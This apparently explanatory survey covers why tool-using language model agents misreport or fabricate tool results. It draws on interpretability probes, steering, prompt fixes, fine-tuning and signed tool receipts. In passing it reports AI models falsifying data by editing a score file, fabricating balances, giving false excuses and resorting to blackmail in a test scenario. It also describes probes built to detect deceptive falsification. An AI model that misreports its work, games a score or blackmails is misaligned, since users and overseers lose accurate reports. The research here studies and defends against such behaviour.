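In MemToC, a model that had correctly named Harry Morgan from memory switched to McLean Stevenson when the tool returned that name. The tool result may have displaced the right answer inside the model, or the model may still have represented the right answer but not used it. The same question arises when the tool returns a share price of $247.83 and the model answers $180. The tool's figure is still in the context, but it may not have reached the part of the computation that picks the next token.

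The remedy depends on whether the model still represents the correct value. A model that has lost the value needs to get it again, whereas one that still has it may only need to select it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have looked inside the model.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A *hidden state* is the list of numbers in the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

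| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict something from hidden states, such as whether a tool result was wrong | The hidden states contain information about it |
| Lens | Convert a hidden state from a middle layer into a ranked list of tokens | Which tokens that state tends to make the model write |
| Sparse autoencoder | Train a second network to describe each hidden state as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from many thousands | Which recurring patterns are active |
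| Steering | Change the hidden state while the model is running, for example by strengthening a feature | Whether the change affects the answer |

Only steering tests cause and effect. A probe can succeed by using information that the model itself ignores.

The MemToC study used the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

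J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ for token t, E is the average, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn hidden states into token scores. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, with the highest-scoring token at rank 1.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of whether models use what the lens reads. In one test, Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

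The averaging is a weakness, though. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average need not behave like any individual case. If a small change raised a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 3 in the rest, the average effect would be zero even though the score changed in every context.

### The model's own answer can still rank first

Varlamov and colleagues applied the lens to cases where a model had answered correctly from memory and then received a wrong tool result. They took readings at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied, and recorded the best rank its earlier answer reached across a range of layers. As a control, they looked up the ranks of answers to other questions in the same readings.

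| Model | Median rank when the model followed the tool | Median rank when it kept its own answer | Median rank of answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 1 | 1 | 421 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 1 | 1 | 421 |
| gemma-2-9b | 2 | 1 | 538 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26,145 | 34,800 | 36,598 |

Llama's own answer typically ranked first whether or not Llama gave it. In the first run, it was among the top 20 tokens in 38 of the 41 cases where Llama followed the tool. The tool result had not displaced the right answer, at least in Llama, and Gemma's results were similar.

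Qwen's own answer never reached the lens's top 20, but it ranked just as low when Qwen was about to give it. The lens apparently can't find this kind of information in Qwen, so we can't tell from the reading whether Qwen had lost the answer.

An answer can also rank highly because it appears elsewhere in the prompt, which was true in most cases where models kept their own answers. When Varlamov and colleagues removed every case with the answer in the prompt, the model's own answer was still in the top 20 in 25 of 26 cases where Llama followed the tool and 21 of 24 where Gemma did.

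They describe the result as suggestive rather than as evidence about mechanism. It covers only one set of questions and one position in the prompt. The mix of cases was also unusual, because Llama kept its own answer in 55 of the 96 cases in the first run, far more often than in the main benchmark.

Since Llama's answer ranked first in both groups, the rank can't explain why the model sometimes kept it and sometimes didn't. A swap like the one with the spider could test whether the pattern for a name affects the choice. If researchers strengthened the pattern for "Harry" just before the reply and the model then answered Harry Morgan, the pattern would have affected the choice. But the swap might do nothing, because a model may be able to copy a name from a tool result without using the patterns that the lens reads. When Anthropic removed those patterns, Claude could still pull facts out of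 a passage about as well as before.

### Signs that a model has registered the error

Sometimes the model's written reasoning shows that it still has the right value, so no lens is needed to find it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* describes agents that questioned a tool result and stated the correct value, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

The researchers also looked for signs of the error in hidden states. Agents solved arithmetic problems with a code tool, and the researchers altered some of the results by multiplying every number in the output by a random factor. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. They then trained a probe on the hidden state just after the first tool result. They used only cases in which the agent went on to accept the tool's number, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting whether the agent would reject it.

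The probe's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen altered case above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On problems that the probe hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B. Hidden states therefore differed reliably between right and wrong results, even when the agent treated those results alike.

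This doesn't show that the hidden states contained the right answer, because the probe may have detected something superficial. For example, raising a product of 132 by 3.7% gives 136.884, and the decimals alone could reveal the error, since the result should be a whole number.

To test whether the difference affects the model's behavior, the researchers averaged it into a single direction and added that direction to the hidden states of agents working on 100 new problems. This made the hidden states more like those that follow an altered result. The table shows what happened when the tool returned wrong results.

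| Model and strength of the push | Adopted the wrong result | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, none | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.25 | 45% | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B, 1 | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, none | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 0.25 | 25% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, −0.5 | 29% | 36% |

A small push helped Qwen a little. A large one made it stop giving the tool's number, but it almost never gave the right one instead, and its accuracy when the tool was correct fell from 100% to 10%. Gemma's accuracy improved when the researchers pushed the opposite way. The probe had separated Gemma's cases perfectly, so a direction can identify errors very well without being useful for controlling the model.

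### Steering between the tool and memory

Varlamov and colleagues tried to steer models more selectively using sparse autoencoders. They used hundreds of cases with a wrong tool result to pick one set of features that were more active when a model kept its own answer and another set that were more active when it followed the tool. They then weakened one set and strengthened the other at the last token of the prompt, and tested the effect on 40 cases in each direction.

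Pushing gemma towards the tool's answer worked. Among cases in which it had mostly kept its own answer, the share that followed the tool rose from 3% to 28%, and a later run with stronger edits produced a rise of 35 percentage points. Even here, the push was imprecise. In the first run, the share of answers from memory fell by 53 points while the share that followed the tool rose by only 25, so more than half of the lost memory answers were replaced by answers that matched neither source.

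Pushing Gemma and Llama towards memory raised the share of answers from memory by at most 5 percentage points, or two cases out of 40. The researchers had decided in advance not to pursue a gain of less than 15 points. At high strengths, tool-following fell by 30 to 35 points in several setups, but the models didn't return to their own answers.

The features suggest why. Of the 80 that best separated the two kinds of case, only five concerned particular people or facts. Features linked to keeping memory included words for contrast, incorrectness and evidence, while those linked to following the tool included online search and direct quotation. Varlamov and colleagues interpret this as the difference between disagreeing and copying. Strengthening the features for disagreement can stop a model from repeating the name McLean Stevenson, but it doesn't supply the name Harry Morgan.

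The feature selection method may have guaranteed this. A feature for Harry Morgan would help with only one question, so it couldn't rank highly for separating cases across hundreds of questions. The autoencoders also didn't reproduce between 23% and about half of the variation in the hidden states, and the missing part might have included the answers. The experiment shows that this kind of push couldn't restore the right answer, which is compatible with the lens finding that Llama still represented it.

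All of this steering used an earlier version of MemToC, and Varlamov and colleagues don't present the results as evidence about the current version. Revisions to the benchmark have changed other results substantially. Models repeated wrong answers 15 to 22 points more often after one revision replaced nearly all of the wrong tool values.

### "The tool output states Grace Kelly"

In a last attempt, Varlamov and colleagues edited the hidden states over the tool's output, which was 6 to 19 tokens long, and left the prompt text unchanged. They hoped that weakening the model's internal copy of the wrong answer would let the right one take its place.

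Edits weak enough to leave the models writing normally still produced only small gains, of 10 points for gemma and 12.5 for Llama. With stronger edits, gemma completely stopped following the tool, and its own answer appeared in 15% to 17.5% more cases, as counted after a manual check. But a third of its replies degenerated into repeating the tool's description. The recovered answers were also often attributed to the wrong source. In one, gemma wrote that "the tool output states Grace Kelly", but the tool output contained a different name.

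This is an externalising error because the model attributed its own answer to the tool. It is also a misreport, even if Grace Kelly was the right answer. The role markers and the tool's text were both intact, and the error arose after the model had read them.

The experimenters caused this error by damaging the model's representation of the tool's output, and it appeared only when the edit was strong enough to break many of the replies as well. The experiment shows that a model can report its own answer as the tool's when its internal version of the tool's text is unusable, but not that agents normally make this error. A payload such as `#Zx!!` might create a similar situation without any editing, since the model has a response from the tool but can find no answer in it. Nobody has shown that the edit and such a payload produce the same internal state.

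Varlamov and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference between the two directions. The tool's text stays in the context, where the model can reread it at every token it writes. An edit can disrupt the copying of that text, but it doesn't contain the model's own answer, which the model has to produce from what it learned in training.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Earlier research looked for the parts of a model that handle this choice. The main candidates were *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads might copy an answer from the context while others retrieve a remembered one.

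*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts that gave a false capital for a country. The researchers measured how much each attention head favored the remembered city over the one in the prompt, and chose one head that favored memory and one that favored the context. They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, which reversed its effect. The model now gave the city in the prompt in 86% of the cases where it had originally given the remembered one.

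*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the idea to larger groups of heads. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1,200 heads, the researchers labelled the most influential 5% for each source as "memory heads" and "context heads". They concluded that the conflict arises where the model combines the two streams of information. On this view, both answers are present until a late stage, when one outweighs the other.

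Later tests undermined the idea that heads have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that on ParaConflict, a 2025 benchmark, the same heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed only slightly. The effect of changing several heads at once also didn't equal the sum of their separate effects. A developer therefore couldn't reliably tell where a reported value came from by checking whether a "memory head" was active.

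The choice between context and memory may depend on something more widely shared than a single head. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that Minder and colleagues trained models to choose between the two and found a single direction in one layer that could be adjusted to favor either one. But in the paper's own experiments, copying was easier to induce than recall, which matches the one-sided steering in MemToC.

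A context can suppress a remembered answer even when it doesn't contradict it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked again after a passage about medieval poetry. An earlier study it cites found that six models disregarded the answer they had learned in over 60% of such cases. A competing answer is very unlikely to have replaced the learned one, because the passage didn't offer any.

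The paper also describes two ways a model can make the opposite error and override correct text with its own knowledge. Heads that should copy the text may fail to retain it, or the feed-forward modules, which process one token at a time in each layer, may add too much remembered information. An agent that reported $180 instead of $247.83 might have done so for either reason. In the first case the model loses the tool's figure during processing, and in the second the figure is present but outweighed, so the model may lose the value in some misreports but not in others.

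### Which role does the model assign to the text?

None of these experiments tests whether the model represents which source a value came from. A model could have both values available and still treat its own as the tool's. Ye and colleagues developed *role probes*, which come closer to testing this. A role probe uses each token's hidden state to estimate the probability that the model is treating the token as text from the system prompt, the user, its own reasoning, its reply or a tool.

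They trained the probes on neutral text placed under different role markers, and left out the hidden states of the markers themselves. The probe therefore had to learn how a marker changes the model's representation of the words that follow. It also had to pass two checks before they used it:

1. It had to identify roles accurately in neutral text that it hadn't seen.
2. It had to identify them in real conversations, although its training included none.

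The second check guards against a probe that has merely learned quirks of the artificial text.

Ye and colleagues used these probes to study malicious instructions hidden in tool results, but they would also suit the bank example. Suppose the agent receives `#Zx!!` and reports the $4,000 it had guessed in its reasoning. If the probe classified the guess as tool text just before the report, that would support source confusion. If the probe still classified it as reasoning, the agent would more likely have represented the guess correctly as its own and reported it anyway. The test wouldn't work for a balance the agent invents as it writes the report, because there would be no earlier text to classify.

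### Detecting false reports from hidden states

If hidden states differ between true and false reports, a developer could use them to flag false ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested this on agents that behaved deceptively under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, which overstates the probe's usefulness as an alarm. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

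Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that takes many turns. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have about a one in three chance of at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

The researchers also ran these probes on a different model from the one that produced the false reports. Gemini's hidden states are not public, so they fed its transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model. The result shows that a model reading a transcript can represent signs of falsification, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the false statement. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) warns that even when a transcript is replayed in the same model, an apparent signal may be a product of the reconstruction if the reconstructed prompt differs from the original.

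In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the lens on the model while it was falsifying data. The model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, and "realistic" as it decided on the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible.

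Readings like these could help separate motivated misreports from honest errors, since an agent that has simply misread a log should not represent its report as manipulation. But this is only one case, and "manipulation" can also just mean changing data. The researchers would have a stronger case if removing the pattern made the model less likely to falsify the scores. They ran this kind of test on another behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never resorted to blackmail in a particular scenario, but it sometimes did after they removed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it had recognised the scenario as a test.

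Other detectors check the tool call instead of the report. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could detect kinds of calling error they had not been trained on. This suggests that models have a fairly general representation of whether a call is correct. But a model can make a correct call and then fabricate the report, so such a probe would miss many of the cases that matter here.

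Accurate detection is also weak evidence of which part of the model causes an error. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) detected unnecessary and missing calls almost as well with 35 to 59 selected neurons as with thousands. But random sets of neurons, matched to the selected ones, did equally well. The relevant information seems to be spread so widely that a detector can find it almost anywhere, including in parts of the model that don't influence the decision. The classifiers that Yin and colleagues trained on each layer have the same limitation.

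Switching features off doesn't necessarily solve this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) set the most important features to zero and checked whether a probe's prediction changed. This shows which features the probe relies on, but it couldn't have affected the model's own tool call. Testing whether those features cause the model's decisions would have required removing them while the model was still writing.

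## What new prompts and extra training change

If a single change makes misreports rarer, it may also show what caused them, but only when the competing explanations predict different results. For example, telling the model to recheck the tool output could catch an invented account balance whether the model had confused it with a tool result, recalled a typical figure or written one out of habit. A remedy reveals more if it leaves the tool result unchanged and alters only what the model must report about it.

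### One line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues tested such a remedy on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tool still returned `#Zx!!` or another unusable payload. The researchers kept the deployment prompt's instruction to base the answer on the tool's value, and added an instruction to begin each answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or, whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, "retrieval_status: FAILED". The added instruction listed examples of unusable values, such as a null, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text.

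They compared this with two instructions to verify that the payload contained the requested information. One replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value, and the other was used alongside it.

| Instruction | Dishonest answers (of 688) | Rate | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prompt alone | 97 | 14.10% | | |
| Verify, instead of relying on the tool's value | 31 | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
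| Verify, as well as relying on the tool's value | 45 | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Status line | 6 | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

The researchers chose the status line from five candidates using half of the 16 domains, then tested it on the other half, so its success is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice. However, they tested it on only one model.

It also worked in prompts from three agent frameworks, but less well. Dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt (on the held-out domains), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. The reduction for smolagents was about half, compared with 94% for the researchers' own prompt.

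A simple program can check the status line and warn the user if it is marked FAILED or missing. Between 99.69% and 99.89% of the answers marked FAILED were honest, while answers without the line contained fabrications 45.8% to 49.1% of the time. Some answers correctly marked FAILED still gave a false excuse.

### Why would naming a failure help?

Sethi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the *named failure state*. All three instructions tell the model to check the payload, but only the status line includes something the model may do instead of answering. The researchers also conclude that the instruction to rely on the tool was not the main problem. Removing it worked only 2 percentage points better than keeping it and adding a check, and it worked worse in another version of the test.

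The status line changes several things at once. It names a failure state, makes the model choose a status before it writes an answer, and lists payloads that closely match the benchmark's failure types. A model that used to report "[REDACTED]" as a value may have stopped only because the list shows that placeholders don't count as values. Testing the list and the status line separately would show how much each contributes.

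Whichever part works, the result limits how much the interface can explain. The status line adds no information about the particular call, and the envelope is still marked "ok", yet the model recognised nearly all the failures once it had to classify them. It therefore already had enough information to recognise them. The result is also hard to explain by source confusion, because a model that mistook its own figure for the tool's should have written OK.

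The two main remaining possibilities are that the model writes a typical answer unless something makes it check, or that training taught it that an answer is expected even when it has none.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* favors the second possibility for at least some false reports, because the tools in its tests had visibly failed. The researchers compared a plain prompt, an instruction to be transparent about failures, and a format with four required fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

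| Prompt | Claimed false success | Made up details | Gave a useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Transparency instruction | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Required fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The model could already see the failure, so the required fields can't have helped by revealing it. With the plain prompt, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85.0% of responses when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, but almost never when the request was neutral. This suggests that the format helped by letting models give the user a disappointing answer in an acceptable way. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differed as well as how hard the user pressed. Like the status line, the format also combines several changes.

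### What happens when the tool works?

Every payload in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark is unusable, so they didn't measure how often the model would write FAILED after receiving a usable balance. A model that wrote FAILED every time and declined to answer would get a perfect score.

Even a low rate of false flags could matter because most tool calls succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls fail, in the same mix as in the benchmark, and the status line makes the model reject 1% of the 980 good results. (Both rates are invented.) The status line would reduce the expected number of dishonest answers from 2.8 to 0.2, but customers would lose about ten correct answers. That might be worthwhile for medical records but not for film times.

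*Failure-Transparent Agents* has the same gap because it includes no tasks in which the tool succeeds. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) included such tasks in *When Tools Lie*. They gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and secretly replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. In one condition, the harness intercepted the first answer and told the model to check its work before submitting again.

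This forced check raised accuracy on the corrupted problems from 72.4% to 100% for Haiku and from 81.5% to 100% for Sonnet. When the tools worked correctly, each model wrongly challenged a result in one of 31 problems, and neither lost accuracy. With so few problems, the true rate of false challenges could be as high as about 17%.

Models did much worse when checking was optional. Two other conditions offered a separate verification tool. The models could usually find the error, but they used the tool on only 7 of 54 corrupted problems in one condition and 19 of 55 in the other. Accuracy stayed at about 80%.

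The forced check doesn't show why the models had accepted the wrong value. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. In 11 of 55 cases, the model repeated the call and got the true result, because only one call was corrupted. Repeating a database lookup wouldn't help if the database kept returning `#Zx!!`.

### When the tool admits that it found nothing

Changing the tool's message instead of the prompt tests the interface explanation more directly. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) used 557 questions and a search tool over 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question twice, once normally and once after removing every passage that could answer it. An ordinary search tool still returns its five best matches after the removal, so the agent receives irrelevant text with no sign that the search has failed.

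They then had the tool reply that it had found no reliable results. The table shows how often agents declined to answer the unanswerable questions.

| Agents | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, with a prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence | Tool that admits failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

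This strongly supports the interface explanation for the first group. Most of these agents' wrong answers disappeared when the tool reported that it had found nothing, even though the prompt and model were unchanged. The message worked even better when it also suggested trying another query or replying "unknown". For Haiku, that addition raised the rate of declining by 23 percentage points, which fits the idea that models need an explicit alternative to answering. A warning placed above the irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

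The two larger Claude models mostly answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions. A visible failure was not enough to change this, and permission in the system prompt to answer "unknown" had more effect. An answer from memory is a misreport only if the agent implies that the search supplied it. Chandradevan and colleagues scored whether answers were right, but not whether agents were open about where the answers came from.

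Another agent, Search-R1, did misreport: it declined to answer less than 1% of the time even when the tool reported that it had failed, and in 72% of its wrong answers its reasoning described a finding it had never received. Search-R1 learned to search by reinforcement learning that rewarded only exact answers, never "unknown". The training explanation predicts this behavior, but the experiment didn't test the same model before that training, so the reward may not be the cause.

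The researchers knew which questions were unanswerable, but a real search tool would have to estimate this. With a simple detector based on search scores, Qwen3-8B declined 25.7% of the unanswerable questions in each of the two question sets, compared with more than 90% when the tool always identified them correctly. Stricter detectors caught more failures but also withheld more good results.

### Reasoning and honesty instructions

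*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning, and that it rose for every model and every type of fault. This is the opposite of what the source-confusion explanation predicts. If agents often mistake guesses in their reasoning for tool results, removing the reasoning should make fabrication less common.

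The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% against 45.5%), so the additional fabrications replaced admissions of failure, and the agents probably had not become worse at the tasks. Some agents may still confuse a guess with a result, but in these tasks reasoning prevented more fabrication than it caused.

Models trained to reason don't necessarily have the same advantage. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials with six models, in which reasoning versions noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions changed their plans more often but recovered no better. That experiment compared versions with different training, whereas the other experiment removed reasoning from the same model.

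The agents in those trials flagged plausible wrong values 58.8% of the time, but they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. Prompting them to check after every call didn't raise detection of wrong values to the 91.3% rate for declared errors. Asking for a check may therefore help less when the result contains few signs of an error.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also tested an honesty prompt, a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and correct answers fell by only 0.7 points. Most of the improvement came in cases with visible errors, and none came in cases with partial data. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission and from 13% to 7% after a request to log in.

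These agents already had a clear error message, so the honesty prompt gave them no new information about the failure. The prompt may have made admitting failure seem more acceptable, as the training explanation would predict. Or it may have made them stop sooner, before they reached a wrong answer by another method.

A prompt can also replace one kind of misreport with another. The privacy instruction in Singh's experiment led to more false excuses, so a test of an honesty prompt should count both false excuses and invented values.

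### Telling a model when to trust itself

The remedies so far mostly concern missing results. MemToC's prompts address the conflict between a tool result and prior knowledge. Varlamov and colleagues added one of three instructions after the tool's output:

- The warning prompt noted that tool outputs may be wrong or out of date, and told the model to weigh them against its own knowledge.
- The source-priority prompt told the model to trust its own knowledge if it was confident, and otherwise to follow the tool.
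- The abstain-and-flag prompt told the model to mention any disagreement, and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right.

The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B responded with one wording of the main instructions.

| Prompt | Kept its own correct answer when the tool was wrong | Followed a correct tool when its own answer was wrong | Declined to answer after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
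| Standard | 9.3% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| Warning | 21.0% | 75.1% | 16.4% |
| Source-priority | 50.6% | 79.4% | 29.7% |
| Abstain-and-flag | 12.3% | 23.5% | 89.7% |

The source-priority row looks like the best tradeoff. Llama kept its own correct answer 41.3 percentage points more often and followed a correct tool only 8.4 points less often. But MemToC's tools are wrong half the time, and real tools are usually much more accurate.

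Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, and Llama is right 30% of the time from memory, about as often as in this test. If their errors are independent, the cases in which exactly one of them is right divide as follows:

tool right, model wrong: 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665

model right, tool wrong: 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015

The tool is therefore right in 97.8% of these cases. Llama would answer about 86% of them correctly with the standard prompt (0.978 × 87.8% + 0.022 × 9.3%), but only about 79% with the source-priority prompt. The source-priority prompt helps only if the tool is right in fewer than about 83% of such disagreements.

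The last column shows another drawback. With the standard prompt, Llama usually declined to answer after an explicit error, but with the warning it declined only 16.4% of the time. The warning may have encouraged it to answer from memory, which was wrong on about 70% of the questions.

Three prompts, each tested on four models, made the models keep more of their correct answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, averaged over three wordings. Only three of those gains appeared with every wording. Instructions can therefore change how much weight a model gives to its own knowledge, but the results don't show that prior knowledge causes most misreports. These prompts could also make models ignore tool results more often, because they led some models to reject correct ones.

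Other prompts had smaller drawbacks. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reports tests on six models with both correct and altered tool results. Telling models to investigate conflicts by making more tool calls reduced the use of wrong results from 40.2% to 30.4% for a code tool and from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling them to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced the use of wrong search results further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Unlike consulting memory, making more tool calls can give an agent new and better evidence.

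### Training on better answers

Varlamov and colleagues also tried two kinds of extra training. *Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model a prompt and a good answer, and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also shows it a worse answer, and teaches it to favor the good one over the bad one. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO reduces the loss

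L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

Here π is the model's current probability of giving an answer, π₀ is its probability before training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, sets the scale. In the M\*A\*S\*H example, Harry Morgan is the preferred answer and McLean Stevenson is the rejected one. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of Harry Morgan and halves the probability of McLean Stevenson, the loss falls to 0.63.

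Each question appeared once with a correct tool result and once with a wrong one, so the model couldn't succeed by always trusting or always distrusting the tool. The researchers trained each model on half the questions and tested it on the other half. They counted a method as successful if the model kept more of its correct answers without a detectable drop in how often it followed correct results. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

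| Model | Fine-tuning: kept its own correct answer | Fine-tuning: followed a correct tool | DPO: kept its own correct answer | DPO: followed a correct tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +14.3 | No clear change | +5.8 | No clear change |
| gemma-2-9b | +17.0 | +5.6 | +9.3 | No clear change |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No improvement | +5.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mistral-7B | +41.8 | −27.6 | +6.0 | −4.5 |

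Gemma's improvement with fine-tuning is the most encouraging result because the model got better at using both sources with every wording. The test questions were new, so training probably helped Gemma use answers it already had, which fits the evidence that it still represented them. Fine-tuning mostly made Mistral rely less on tools. After a tool error, Mistral also declined to answer 57.7 percentage points less often.

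When results are averaged over wordings, 19 of 20 combinations of a model with a prompt or training method reduced how often the model declined to answer after tool errors or on unanswerable questions. There were some exceptions with individual wordings. For example, with the wording used in the table of prompts, abstain-and-flag raised the rate at which Qwen declined after tool errors from 88.8% to 100%.

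The training examples may explain part of this loss. They always favored the correct answer and never "unknown", even when the tool was wrong and the model couldn't answer from memory. The four models had answered at most 30% of the questions correctly from memory, so much of the training encouraged them to state names and dates they couldn't recall. After training, seven of the eight combinations declined to answer less often after tool errors, although most of the drops were small. This is direct but modest evidence that training on finished answers can make models less likely to decline when they don't have an answer.

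Larger models didn't benefit much either. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* describes similar training for three models with 20 to 31 billion parameters. DPO reduced their use of wrong search results by at most 4.7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whether or not the search results were right, helped one model but made the other two slightly more likely to repeat wrong results.

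Training can also target honesty directly. Yin and colleagues used DPO on the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned tool use with written reasoning, favoring answers that admitted when a tool was missing. With no tools available, tool hallucination fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the average reward on ordinary tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. The lower reward makes it harder to tell whether the model learned to recognise missing tools or became more reluctant to use any tool.

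## Provenance tags and checks against the tool log

Prompts and extra training work only if they change what the model writes. Developers can also check the model's report against the harness's record of the calls, without changing the model. Whoever or whatever does the checking has to know which call each claim is supposed to come from. A *provenance tag* is a label that links a piece of text or a claim to the call or speaker it came from.

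### Where a tag can go

A developer can add provenance tags in three places. The harness can label each tool result in the context with the call that produced it, and perhaps with a note about how reliable the source is. These labels are similar to existing role markers and help only if the model uses them. The model can cite a call identifier after each claim in its report. The harness can also record every call and result in a log that the model can't write to.

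These records deserve different amounts of trust. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates links that the harness recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent merely declared, which are the weakest. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that uses similar labels for the files its agent produces. A link is "observed" if a tool names the file it works on, and "declared" if only the model asserts it. The software never upgrades a declared link.

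Suppose the bank gives its agent a second tool, which lists payments, and the customer asks about November. The log contains two calls:

| Call | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| call_1 | Balance of ACCT-88213-K | ok, 1950.75 |
| call_2 | Payments from ACCT-88213-K in November | ok, 3 payments |

The agent's report makes three claims and cites a call for each. A program can check them one at a time:

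| Claim | Cited call | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Your balance is $1,950.75 | call_1 | The value and the account match |
| You made five payments in November | call_2 | The log has three payments |
| Your overdraft limit is $500 | call_3 | No such call exists |

Without the tags, the program would have to look for a 5 anywhere in the log, and it might find one in the date of a 5 November payment. The overdraft claim fails the check even if the limit is $500, because the agent had no tool result to take it from.

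### Tool receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, built a system that makes this comparison for each answer:

1. The harness runs a call and writes a receipt for it.
2. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, with an instruction to tag each claim in its answer.
3. The model writes the answer, followed by a list of its claims, the type of each claim and the receipt that supports it.
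4. A program compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how far it could verify them.

A receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time and duration of the call, the number of results, and key facts such as the sender of an email. It also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.

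Basu's six types of claim come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people can know something. Most of the examples below are Basu's.

| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | Alice sent you three emails | The receipt has the same count and facts |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The emails behind the inference exist |
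| Comparison | Alice writes more often than Bob | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | No emails matched your search | The receipt records zero results |
| No evidence | Any claim without a source | None; the program flags the claim |

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, two thirds of which contained a deliberate error.

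| Error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Citing a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| Claiming that a search found nothing when it had results | 91.3% |
| Changing a fact | 89.1% |
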